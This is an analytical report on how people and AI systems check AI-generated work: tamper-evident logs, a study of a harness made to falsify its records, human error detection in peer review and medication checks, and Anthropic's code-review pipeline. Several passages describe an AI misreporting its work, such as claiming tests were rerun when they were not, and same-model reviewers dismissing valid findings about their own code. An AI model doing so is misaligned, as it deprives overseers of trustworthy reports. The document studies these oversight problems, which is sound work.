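Whoever controls the whole file can change an entry and recompute the later fingerprints, so an outside party must keep a copy of the latest one. Even then, the chain can reveal only changes made after an entry was written. If the model had originally logged 380 instead of 410, the chain would have ended in 48 and passed every check.

Dai and colleagues made a real harness falsify its records. In 14 runs it omitted the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence that the model never wrote. All 28 false records passed the harness's own hash-chain check. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

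Dai and colleagues caught all 28 cases by using a script to compare the harness's record with an independent log. Logging software recorded every message between the harness and the model, every process started, and every file changed. The harness could not write to this log. Anything that appeared only in the log was an omission, and anything that appeared only in the harness's record was an invention or a rewrite.

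The researchers also altered single entries in otherwise genuine records to see whether readers would notice without the independent log. The last row of the table comes from a different set of runs, for which they set the comparison rules beforehand.

| Method of checking | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 reads the record | 49% | 5% |
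| DeepSeek V4 Pro reads the record | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the record | 85% | 42% |
| Three people read the record and vote | 37% | 10% |
| A script compares the record with the independent log | 64 of 66 (97%) | 0 of 84 |

The AI readers also overestimated how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words. The share of quoted passages they counted as having such support was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. A reader that can't tell an agent's statement that the tests passed from the output of the tests will have trouble judging a record.

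An independent writer can also record a falsehood. In another test, Dai and colleagues made a harness turn failing test results into passing ones before the model saw them, so the message log contained the false results. The process log exposed the change because it had recorded that the tests failed. Similarly, if a model writes that it reran the tests when it didn't, even a perfect log of its messages will contain the false statement, however the log is stored. To check the statement, a reader has to look for evidence of the test run itself.

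### The cost of reading long logs

Fuller records take longer to read. At about three words to four tokens and 250 words a minute, a person would need roughly 15 minutes to read Song's typical 5,000-token review and two and a half hours to read the 50,000-token session behind the work. An independent log adds more material. The logs Dai and colleagues tested had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records they checked, and when stored they actually took up 2.78 times as much space as those records.

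If an AI agent does the reading, it too may not finish. Smyth and colleagues found that in 17.8% of the runs where agents touched every file, they read less than half of the lines. Agents read the smallest share in the two tasks with the most text. More material also doesn't necessarily help agents that do read it. When Dai and colleagues gave AI readers the independent log along with the record, the readers were no better at naming the fault in a run.

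It takes much less work to have a program compare the accounts and to read only where they differ. Dai and colleagues needed about 230 lines of code for their logging and comparison, plus 15 to 26 lines for each record format. The retailer could start with a simpler script that lists the complaint logs reported as counted next to the ones the model opened. If the lists match, the retailer can spend its reading time on the counts. If a branch is missing from the second list, someone knows which part of the log to read.

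## Trials with human reviewers

Medical journals planted errors in manuscripts to test their reviewers decades before anyone tried it with AI models. Hospitals have long had a second nurse check certain medicines before the first nurse gives them. Research on both practices shows how well people find errors in work they did not produce, which matters for AI-generated work because a person often makes the final decision to release it.

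### Planted errors at medical journals

Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses with the authors' permission, and sent it to 420 reviewers. According to the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), 221 sent in reports, and the median reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Nobody commented on more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference. One group did not know it was in a study, and its results did not differ significantly from the others'.

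Baxt and colleagues planted ten major errors in a manuscript. The 203 reviewers found about a third of them, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Reviewers could have found that error without logs, code or raw data, by comparing the manuscript's results with its conclusions.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested whether training helps. They randomly assigned 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a British medical journal, to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. They sent every reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, before any training, then 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they found 29% to 33% of the major errors in each paper.

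Training reviewers had a small, temporary effect. According to ASAPbio, an organisation that works to reform scientific publishing, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group after the training, but the advantage was gone six months later. Trained reviewers also became more likely to recommend rejection.

These counts may understate how many errors the reviewers noticed, because some may have stopped listing errors once they had enough to reject the paper. One reviewer who took part in the BMJ's eight-error test later wrote to Times Higher Education that the report had listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller list on request. But if early stopping explained most of the low scores, reviewers who rejected the paper should have reported fewer errors than those who didn't, and Schroter and colleagues found that they reported more. Biased randomisation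 was the error that reviewers caught most often. More than 60% of those who rejected the paper reported it, compared with less than 40% of the rest. Most of the reviewers who didn't reject the paper had either missed the problem or not thought it worth mentioning.

Two reviewers who each find 29% of the errors would together find about half if they missed errors independently. They would probably find fewer in practice, because some errors were much easier to spot than others. Adding a reviewer with different skills may be more useful. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* examined 22 randomised trials and found little evidence that training or checklists improve reviews. Adding a reviewer with statistical expertise improved the final manuscripts in the two trials that tested this, though both were at the same journal.

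The best AI systems tested by Litvak and by Nguyen and colleagues caught a little over 70% of planted errors, more than twice the share that the journals' reviewers found. The comparison is unfair because the papers and errors were different, and because a person who has already decided to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. Still, the results mean that review by a human expert is a weaker assurance than it sounds.

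### Double-checking medicines

Suppose a child's chart calls for 4 ml of a medicine, and a nurse misreads it and draws up 5 ml. In an independent check, a second nurse reads the chart, works out the dose and looks at the syringe without hearing the first nurse's figure. In a primed check, the first nurse holds up the syringe and says it contains 5 ml. The second nurse correctly confirms this, but the child still gets the wrong dose.

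Double-checking is common, but *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, concludes that there is not enough evidence to say whether it leads to fewer errors than a single check. Nurses carried out the required double checks for between 52% and 97% of doses, depending on the study. Only three studies reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones.

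One hospital study did record which kind of check nurses performed. Over 22 weeks in 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these, and the nurses performed one for 36 (1%). They performed a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%) and an incomplete check or none for the other 231.

When hospital policy required a double check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses that were double-checked and 71 per 100 that were not. An error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so it was not necessarily dangerous. The difference was still not significant after the researchers adjusted for the nurse, the patient and the circumstances. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

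The figure of 72 comes almost entirely from primed checks. The researchers saw only 43 independent checks among all 5,140 doses, too few to calculate a separate error rate for them.

Priming can't be the whole explanation. Where the policy left the decision to the nurses, they double-checked 416 of 1,577 doses, again almost always with a primed check. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the doses they did not double-check, a significant difference. Nurses who ask for a second opinion may be unsure of a dose and want a real answer. They may also be more careful in general, which an observational study can't rule out.

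Interviews and observations at other children's units suggest why nurses abandon independent checks. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* reports that primed checks emerged as a way to satisfy a rule that two nurses must sign for each medicine. One nurse explained skipping the full process for an unchanged dose by saying, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In these units, a review record with two signatures didn't show that two people had checked the medicine.

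Nurses can miss an error even when they check the step that contains it. In the emergencies simulated for *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were already present when nurses double-checked the medicine, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the check had covered the step that was wrong.

### What an independent check adds

A 2026 randomised trial tested independent checks with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses prepared and gave medicines in simulations with planted errors. Each nurse worked both alone and in a pair whose members checked separately.

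| Nurses | Errors found by one nurse | Errors found by an independent pair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

If one nurse finds 66.3% of the errors, two nurses whose misses are independent should find 88.6%. The pairs found 77.7%, so the second nurse added only about half of the expected gain. A correlation of about 0.49 between their misses would produce the same shortfall in the formula for two reviewers.

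Part of the shortfall came from reduced effort. Early-career nurses found 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair. This is a measured case of people taking less care because someone else will check, an effect otherwise inferred from experiments on bystanders. It may explain why independent checking had no significant effect for these nurses (a drop from 73.0% to 67.0%). Qualitative studies also describe junior nurses failing to correct a senior colleague's error.

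The benefit is real but uneven, and the procedure added about five minutes per set of medicines. The nurses knew they were in a simulation, and on a busy ward the procedure might soon revert to a primed check.

AI reviewers should avoid some of these problems. A fresh session doesn't get bored on its two-hundredth check or defer to a senior colleague, and software can enforce the separation by withholding the author's answer. AI reviewers would still miss errors that are hard for everyone to catch.

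### When people start from a model's review

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to point out faults in code written by ChatGPT. The study was one of the earliest large tests of AI-assisted review, but it is now mainly of historical interest because its models belong to the GPT-4 generation. The researchers compared CriticGPT with paid contractors who had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

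Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code to create known errors. They were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which should have made the test harder for models. But CriticGPT had trained mostly on bugs of this kind, and it caught substantially more of them than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' lower catch rate mainly to their writing fewer comments, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

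CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer reviews tended to contain more of these false alarms. Some contractors therefore edited CriticGPT's reviews. The edited reviews caught about as many bugs as the unedited ones and contained fewer false alarms. They were also more thorough than reviews by contractors who worked without CriticGPT.

The teams' recall is a little disappointing, since a second reader should find something the first one missed. The likely reason is that the contractors were doing a primed check. They began with the model's list, and they commonly kept or deleted its comments but less often added their own. They removed false alarms but did much less searching, so the teams' precision improved while their recall stayed about the same as the model's. The teams might have done better if the contractors had written down their own findings before seeing the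 model's.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", and it found hundreds of errors. Most of those tasks did not involve code. People may have trusted fluent answers too readily, or they may not have known enough to spot the errors.

### Two people check an AI's dossiers

In July 2026, an AI agent at the University of Illinois Chicago compiled dossiers on ten medical researchers whose careers the university had supported. Each dossier listed entries such as grants, media coverage and effects on clinical practice or public policy, with a source for each. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues, 2026), two staff members judged all 507 entries without seeing each other's decisions. They had to open each entry's source before accepting, editing or rejecting the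 entry. In the table, "kept" means accepted or edited.

| | Reviewer B kept | Reviewer B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A kept | 414 | 42 |
| Reviewer A rejected | 20 | 31 |

The reviewers agreed on 445 entries, or 88%. That sounds better than it is, because two people who each keep nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

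κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

At these rejection rates, chance alone would give 78.44% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.8777 − 0.7844)/(1 − 0.7844) = 0.43, which people usually call moderate.

If the university had relied on reviewer A alone, 42 entries that B rejected would have gone into the record. Relying on B alone would have let in 20 that A rejected. Many disputes were about where to draw a line, such as whether a researcher had played a large enough part in a grant, so not all of these entries were mistakes by the agent. On grants, one reviewer often corrected the source of an entry that the other rejected.

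If every rejection marks a real fault, capture-recapture gives an estimate of 51 × 73/31 ≈ 120 faulty entries. The two reviewers found 93 of these, which leaves about 27 among the entries that both kept. The estimate is rough, because disputed judgements raise it and faults that both reviewers tend to miss lower it.

Of the 93 entries that at least one reviewer rejected, 33 cited a weak source, such as a directory page offered as a researcher's profile. Another 22 described something that was not a real impact, and 16 overstated the researcher's role. Only four had a broken or mismatched link, the closest the agent came to inventing a source. Eight had no source. A program can detect this, and Arvan and colleagues later wrote a simple filter that flags 21 of the 507 entries, including all eight.

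### Signs of undue trust

In the dossier study, each reviewer spent a median of 14 minutes per researcher, and the median dossier had 44.5 entries, which works out to about 19 seconds per entry. That is long enough to open a page and see that it mentions the right person, but hardly long enough to read a paper and decide whether it supports a claim about patients' health. Arvan and colleagues present the 14 minutes as a saving compared with the 15 hours that staff estimate they need to compile a dossier by hand, but such a short review also raises doubts about how closely the reviewers checked the entries.

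Reviewer A rejected 10% of the entries and reviewer B rejected 14%, so neither was simply approving everything. But nobody had planted errors in the dossiers, so there is no way to know how many wrong entries they accepted.

The reviewers also added no entries to the dossiers, possibly because the agent was designed to propose too much rather than too little. In a separate test on the same ten researchers, however, the agent found 27 of 33 known web profiles (82%) for one half of the group and 35 of 46 for the other. If the dossiers had similar gaps, the reviewers did not notice. People who searched by themselves also found 82% for the first half, so the agent wasn't unusually bad at this. But when reviewers read a list of plausible entries, nothing in it prompts them to think of the missing ones.

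Other evidence on trust is mixed. Participants in the DiscoveryAgent trial questioned the AI's findings. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of scientists in the United States and Britain in which 46% of those who save time by using AI spend over a quarter of the time saved checking its output. They also mention a randomised trial at a machine-learning conference in which feedback from a model led reviewers to change their reports, which helps when the feedback is correct.

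An experimenter could measure undue trust directly by planting errors in AI-written work, giving the same work to all reviewers, and showing only some of them a reassuring verdict from an AI model. The effect of the reassurance would be the drop in recall among reviewers who saw the verdict, compared with those who didn't. The hospital studies suggest that this drop could be large, since a primed check is similar, except that the reassurance comes from a nurse instead of a model.

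### People and models check the same claims

Researchers usually score an AI reviewer by treating human judgements as correct, which can count the AI as wrong when the humans made the mistake. In the audit of 340 statistical claims by Inbar and Tannenbaum, an AI agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of the claims, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. A further check settled the remaining 48 or so and found errors on both sides, so scoring the agent against the human audit would have counted some of its correct answers as errors. Because the further check covered only the disagreements, it could not detect mistakes that the agent and the people had both made.

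The same doubt applies to *RECLAIM* (2026), in which AI agents tried to reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers. An auditor running Claude Sonnet 5 graded the attempts, and its verdicts on which claims the agents had reproduced matched those of human graders with an F1 of 0.82. Three people split the 396 attempts, so each attempt had only one human grader. Without a second human grade, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement came from the AI auditor and how much from the people.

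*ReproBridge* (2026) tested AI auditors against a better answer key. Two people traced each of 818 results back to the stored evidence, recorded a first judgement, and then compared judgements until they agreed. Against their final labels, an auditor based on OpenAI's Codex flagged 79.5% of the invalid results, and 88.6% of its flags were correct. One based on Claude flagged 61.5% of the invalid results, and 85.7% of its flags were correct.

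In a third comparison, using an AI agent led to a slight overestimate of how many papers' simulations could be rerun. *Measuring the Re-executability of Published Molecular Docking Claims* (2026) used the agent to extract the details needed to rerun published simulations of how drug molecules bind to proteins. A fixed rule then sorted the papers into four classes based on those details. For 65 papers, two people extracted the same details and a third settled their differences. The rule gave 68% of these papers the same class whether it used the agent's details or the people's. It classed ten as possible to rerun using the agent's details and eight using the people's.

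That study also shows that kappa can be low despite high agreement when most items get the same rating. The two people agreed about one detail in 92% of the papers, but their kappa was only 0.56 because almost every paper reported it. The 0.43 in the dossier study has a similar weakness because the reviewers kept most of the entries.

### Faults that people miss and faults that models miss

Gusev and Bernal Neira report that AI agents reviewing 72 student research projects reliably caught technical problems and faults in code and data, but missed problems of interpretation and context. It therefore makes sense for models to check the calculations and for people to review how they are interpreted.

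This seems right for the calculations. Tracing a number through files is tedious, and people do it badly or not at all. Gusev and Bernal Neira also report that an agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. Some of those concerns may be false alarms, but few journal reviewers would have attempted the calculations.

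People may be better than models at interpretation and still be poor at it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context, and two thirds of Baxt's reviewers overlooked conclusions that did not follow from the results. Omissions are a bigger problem because both people and models miss them. The dossier reviewers added no entries, and all seven errors that every AI system missed in Litvak's experiment were omissions. A list of what the work should contain, written before anyone reads it, would probably help more than another reader.

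Models also struggle to judge whether a piece of research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. That is about 55 pairs, which is within the margin of error of the 46 expected by chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. A model that finds most of the errors in a proposal may therefore still be no use in deciding whether to fund it.

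A person and a model can each find problems the other misses, but the person has to search before seeing the model's findings. OpenAI's contractors saw the model's findings first and mostly removed items from its list. Searching first requires a full reading, which took those contractors about 50 minutes when they worked alone. Few organisations will pay for that on every piece of AI-generated work, but they could do it for a random sample. Comparing the results with those of the usual quick check on the same pieces would show how much the quick check misses.

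## What deployed review systems report

Companies that use AI reviewers every day rarely publish a comparison of that kind. They report what their systems already log, such as how many changes developers later undid and how often engineers rejected a finding. These figures come from real work, but nobody knows how many errors that work contained.

### How the Claude Code team reviews a change

One of the most detailed public accounts comes from the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude writes about 90% of the product's own code. Wang, Osmani and Lunt (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describe what happens to a typical change:

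1. Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that flags suspicious code). A second agent reads the change in a fresh session.
2. The author opens a pull request, which proposes merging the change into the main code. Automatic tests run on several platforms, and a failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks the surviving findings by severity.
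4. The change goes through a separate security review. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. A classifier estimates the risk and requires approval from nobody, one person or two people.
6. A merge queue applies the change to the latest version of the code and runs the checks again.
7. Anthropic's employees try the change first, behind a switch that can turn it off. Users of the latest version get it next, and users of the stable version get it later. The author and an on-call engineer watch for trouble, and can turn the change off, fix it or undo it.

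In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer who blogs as paddo (2026) lists the parts of the code that always need a person's approval: billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the tests. The developer adds that an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

*How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends three kinds of tests for the first step. An end-to-end test goes through a whole feature as a user would, for example from filling a shopping cart to paying. A property test generates thousands of inputs to try to break a rule, such as "an account balance can never become negative". A differential test runs the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and reports any difference.

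Property tests partly solve a problem that Sion and April saw, where an author tested only the cases it had thought of. The testing software picks the inputs, but someone still has to think of the rule to test. A differential test doesn't require anyone to think of a rule, but it won't catch mistakes that the old version also made.

Osmani also reports one of the few figures based on a comparison. When Claude generated structured files in Anthropic's internal tests, having a separate grader check the work against a rubric raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points over an ordinary prompting loop. The gains were largest on the hardest problems.

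### More changes, fewer of them undone

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. To see whether this causes problems, it tracks the rates of incidents and reverts (a revert undoes a merged change). If either rate goes up, Wang and colleagues reason, the team has only moved work from reviewing to repairing, without saving anyone's time.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that developers had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging because the team had moved most of the reading to machines, and a disastrous review process would probably have led to more reverts.

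The number of reverts may still have risen. Suppose the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 50 of them, or 5%. If it merged 2,000 in September and the reverted share fell by 40%, to 3%, it reverted 60. When the number of pull requests doubles, the share has to fall by more than half before users see fewer bad changes.

Smaller pull requests could produce similar figures without any improvement in review. If developers split each of the 1,000 changes in two and the same 50 faults end up in 50 of the 2,000 halves, the share reverted drops from 5% to 2.5%. A better model writing the code would also reduce reverts. To isolate the effect of the review process, the team would have had to keep the old process for a random selection of changes during the same months, and the published figures include no such group.

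Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody noticed, and faults that an engineer handled by turning off the switch or writing a follow-up fix, which the team's process also allows. A fault merged in late September had only a few weeks to be noticed before the article appeared on 15 October, and some faults take much longer. The retailer's stale 28%, for example, would never lead to a revert unless someone redid the division.

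### Fifty rounds in one night

An AI author and an AI reviewer can keep exchanging revisions and comments indefinitely. According to paddo, one of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and prompts the author to rethink the change.

False alarms alone can cause such a loop if it ends only when the reviewer reports nothing. Suppose a pull request has no faults left, but the reviewer still reports something in 95% of rounds. The loop will run for another 20 rounds on average (1/0.05), and about one such pull request in 13 will take more than 50 (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08).

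Real faults can also prolong the rounds of review. paddo had no cap on rounds, and in one large pull request every round found more bugs in the handling of refunds. Many were real, but the previous round's fixes may have introduced some of them. A reviewer can also move on to old code, where there are almost always more faults to find. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code.

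Reviewers may also agree on a problem but not on its solution. In a controlled run described in Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree*, such a disagreement left the review unsettled after three rounds and about half an hour of agent time. The company recommends stopping when reviewers fail to converge.

A cap on review rounds means some real errors will remain when the reviewer stops. The cap probably leaves few additional errors unfound when the same model keeps rereading the same work, since Litvak found no further planted errors by running one model three times. If each round of fixes creates new faults, the design is a more likely cause than any single line, so it makes sense to ask the author to rethink it. The choice of three rounds rather than two or five looks like a judgement call.

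### Testing the reviewer on past incidents

The team turns every past incident into a test case for its reviewer. According to paddo, the team drops any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model unless the person proposing it shows that it raises the score.

Unlike planted errors, these cases are real mistakes that did damage, so nobody had to guess what a realistic error looks like or how subtle to make it. But the sample is biased, because an incident gets into the collection only if the fault slipped past the checks of the time and somebody later noticed it. Bugs that the reviewer already catches don't become incidents, so a new set of instructions could raise the score while making the reviewer worse at catching everyday bugs. The score also measures only recall, so it doesn't count false alarms.

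Small gains in the score may also be luck. A reviewer with a 55% chance of catching each of 40 incidents will catch 22 on average, but in about a quarter of runs it will catch fewer than 19 or more than 25. If a team accepts every change that raises the score from 22 to 24, some of those changes will be useless. Running each version several times helps, as does keeping some incidents out of the tuning set.

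Even so, few teams do this much. paddo had never scored any reviewer and admits not knowing whether Grok "earns its place next to Codex".

### Figures for the product

Anthropic began selling its code reviewer in March 2026, after running it on nearly all its own pull requests for months. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect.

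| Size of change | Pull requests with findings | Average number of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 lines | 84% | 7.5 |
| Under 50 lines | 31% | 0.5 |

The rise from 16% to 54% means that far more changes now get a real comment, but it doesn't measure whether the comments are right. The figure of less than 1% counts only the bad findings that engineers marked, so it misses any they ignored. If 100 of 1,000 findings were false alarms and engineers marked only 8 of them, the published rate would be 0.8%, although the true rate would be 10%. The true rate at Anthropic could well be low, since the voting step exists to remove false alarms, but we can't determine it from this figure.

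Anthropic gives two examples of what the reviewer catches. A one-line change to a live service looked routine but would have broken the service's login system, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have spotted the problem. In the open-source storage software TrueNAS, the reviewer found an old bug, next to the code under review, that wiped stored encryption keys at every sync. Because of bugs like the second, a team might let the reviewer look at old code, even though this can cause endless rounds of review.

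A review took about 20 minutes and cost $15–25 on average. Users can now favor precision or recall by choosing how much the reviewer reports. According to Osmani's *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026), the lowest effort setting shows only the findings the reviewer is most sure about, while higher settings add less certain ones.

The product also now handles more of the steps after review. In March, Anthropic said that approving a pull request was still a human decision. In November, it offered two more agents in beta, one that follows up on pull requests and one for approvals. A single command now opens a pull request, reviews it, fixes the findings that Claude judges valid and watches for new comments for up to seven days. The command will not commit changes to files that set the rules for Claude or its reviewer, so a person has to commit those. But if Claude wrote the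 code, it is judging findings about its own work and could dismiss a valid one.

### When every reviewer is Claude

The bug-finding agents, the voters and the security reviewer in Anthropic's process are all Claude, and paddo objects that they will share Claude's blind spots. The voting step makes this problem easy to overlook. Voting can only remove findings, so it can't catch a bug that all the bug-finding agents miss. If the voters share a misunderstanding, they may also reject a real finding.

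When an AI agent reviews agent-written code, it usually seems to be the same tool that wrote the code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found 928 conversations in public projects in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the same agent did both. The figure doesn't show whether the review took place in a fresh session.

To support the objection, paddo went through logs from 20 September to 27 October 2026. They contained 51 reviews in which Codex, Grok or Gemini checked a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of these, the second model reported at least one bug that Claude confirmed against the code, and in 29 at least one confirmed bug was serious. One serious bug made the software count a refund twice after a payment service timed out. Another let one user read another's files by disguising the slashes in a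 file path. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, and Claude discarded them.

The post sets out several weaknesses in these numbers:

- The Claude reviews ran at medium effort.
- Developers added code between some of the first and second reviews, so Claude had no chance to catch some of the bugs.
- One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews with serious bugs.
- A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo only spot-checked them.

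The 44 serious bugs also came from only about 10 changes, so the 51 reviews are far from 51 independent tests. Claude decided which findings were right, and if it has the blind spots that paddo suspects, it may have discarded some correct ones.

The biggest gap in the logs is the lack of a comparison with a second review by Claude. Any second reading is likely to find something, and in Song's planted-error experiment, another review by the same model also caught errors that the first had missed. The logs are also not a test of Anthropic's process, which uses several agents, because paddo ran an ordinary review.

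paddo had models redo real code changes, and the results give some evidence that Claude repeats its own mistakes. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in four runs at different effort levels, which Claude Sonnet never did in 80 runs. On another change, every model failed. However, these are mistakes in writing code, and a model may notice in review the mistakes it makes when writing.

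The logs are a good reason to try a second model, which takes one extra command. They don't show how much the second model helps, and the cross-model experiments with planted errors are better evidence for that.

### AI reviews for a whole conference

The largest deployment outside software was at AAAI-26, a major AI conference whose submissions had doubled in a year to more than 30,000. Between August and November 2025, each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under a dollar per paper.

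The system used GPT-5. It examined each paper in five stages, covering the story (whether the evidence supports the main claim), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It then compiled a review, criticised its own draft and revised it.

Authors and committee members rated AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. They preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, most clearly for identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points) and for raising points they had not considered (0.61). They preferred the human reviews on the other three, because the AI reviews more often dwelt on minor issues, contained technical errors and gave wrong or unhelpful suggestions.

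Committee members thought that each kind of review caught things the other missed:

| Statement about the AI review | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| It found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points a human reviewer would likely have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

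In written comments, respondents said the AI reviews found technical mistakes that people had missed. Their most common complaint was that the reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. They also said the reviews misread equations and tables and showed a weak grasp of individual research fields. This matches the division between technical faults and faults of interpretation that Gusev and Bernal Neira saw in student projects.

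The survey measures opinions, though, and nobody checked whether the technical errors were real. Respondents knew which reviews came from the AI. Biswas and colleagues also warn that respondents chose whether to take part. Of the 5,834 responses, 2,009 concerned AI reviews, so they covered at most 9% of the reviews the system wrote. The last row of the table is also hard to interpret, because an AI review that didn't change someone's mind may have had nothing important to add, or the reader may have ignored it.

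The organisers measured detection directly by planting 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference and comparing the full system with a single prompt.

| Type of planted error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Story | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.6% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% |
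| All | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The same model found 50% more errors when it looked for one kind of problem at a time. Errors about significance remained the hardest to find, which matches the complaints in the survey.

The system also lost some of the errors it had found. The stage that checked significance caught 82 of the 154 significance errors, but the final reviews named only 69. Some were dropped while the system was compiling and revising its text. The organisers could see this because they had saved the output of every stage. The final reviews alone would not have shown that the system had caught these errors.

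In 100 of the conference's AI reviews, a detection tool and a manual check found only one faulty citation among 1,356, so this common worry turned out to be minor. The faulty citation was to a real paper but listed the wrong venue.

### How often developers act on AI comments

Public software projects keep records of what happened after each review comment, so outside researchers can study AI reviewers without relying on vendors. Their estimates of how often developers act on AI comments range from under 1% to 73%. Much of that range probably comes from differences in what the researchers count as acting on a comment.

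*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 AI review comments in 341 projects and counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its thread as resolved. The resolution rates were 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex. Zhong and colleagues used a stricter test, counting a suggestion as adopted only if the suggested code ended up in the project. In the 300 projects they studied, developers adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions and 56.5% of human ones.

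Developers can mark a comment "resolved" after rejecting it, or accept a comment without marking it. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that in 114 the developer had accepted the comment. In 112, the developer explained that the code was meant to work that way, often for reasons the AI could not have seen. In 67, the comment was wrong. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply, so nobody knows how many of the rest were false alarms.

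A high resolution rate doesn't mean that a reviewer is good at finding errors. Only 18% of Copilot's resolved comments concerned functional defects, and 20% concerned documentation. Codex had the lowest resolution rate, but 89% of its resolved comments concerned functional defects. Developers may accept improved wording in documentation without much thought, while they need time to check a claim that the program is broken.

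Developers sometimes act on review comments without fixing any fault, and they sometimes fix real faults that no test detects. In an experiment by the AI company Imbue (2026), one AI model reviewed code and another made the fixes. In one review, the first model found that a program repeated its set-up every time someone asked for its version number. Fixing this improved the program but didn't change any test result. Other fixes let the code pass more tests.

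AI authors make adoption rates even harder to interpret. If an agent applies every suggestion it receives, the adoption rate will be 100% whether the suggestions are right or wrong. In their study of what makes a comment useful, Cynthia and colleagues excluded comments that only an AI agent had resolved. Such exclusions will matter more as more teams let agents handle comments.

Older figures are lower, but they come from tools that ran on models now far out of date. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of AI comments, depending on the tool. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 tools and over 22,000 comments, though 88% of the comments came from a single tool. Comments were more likely to lead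 to changes if they were short and included code, or if a developer had asked for the review. The result for requested reviews resembles the hospital study, in which double checks were associated with fewer errors when nurses chose to make them.

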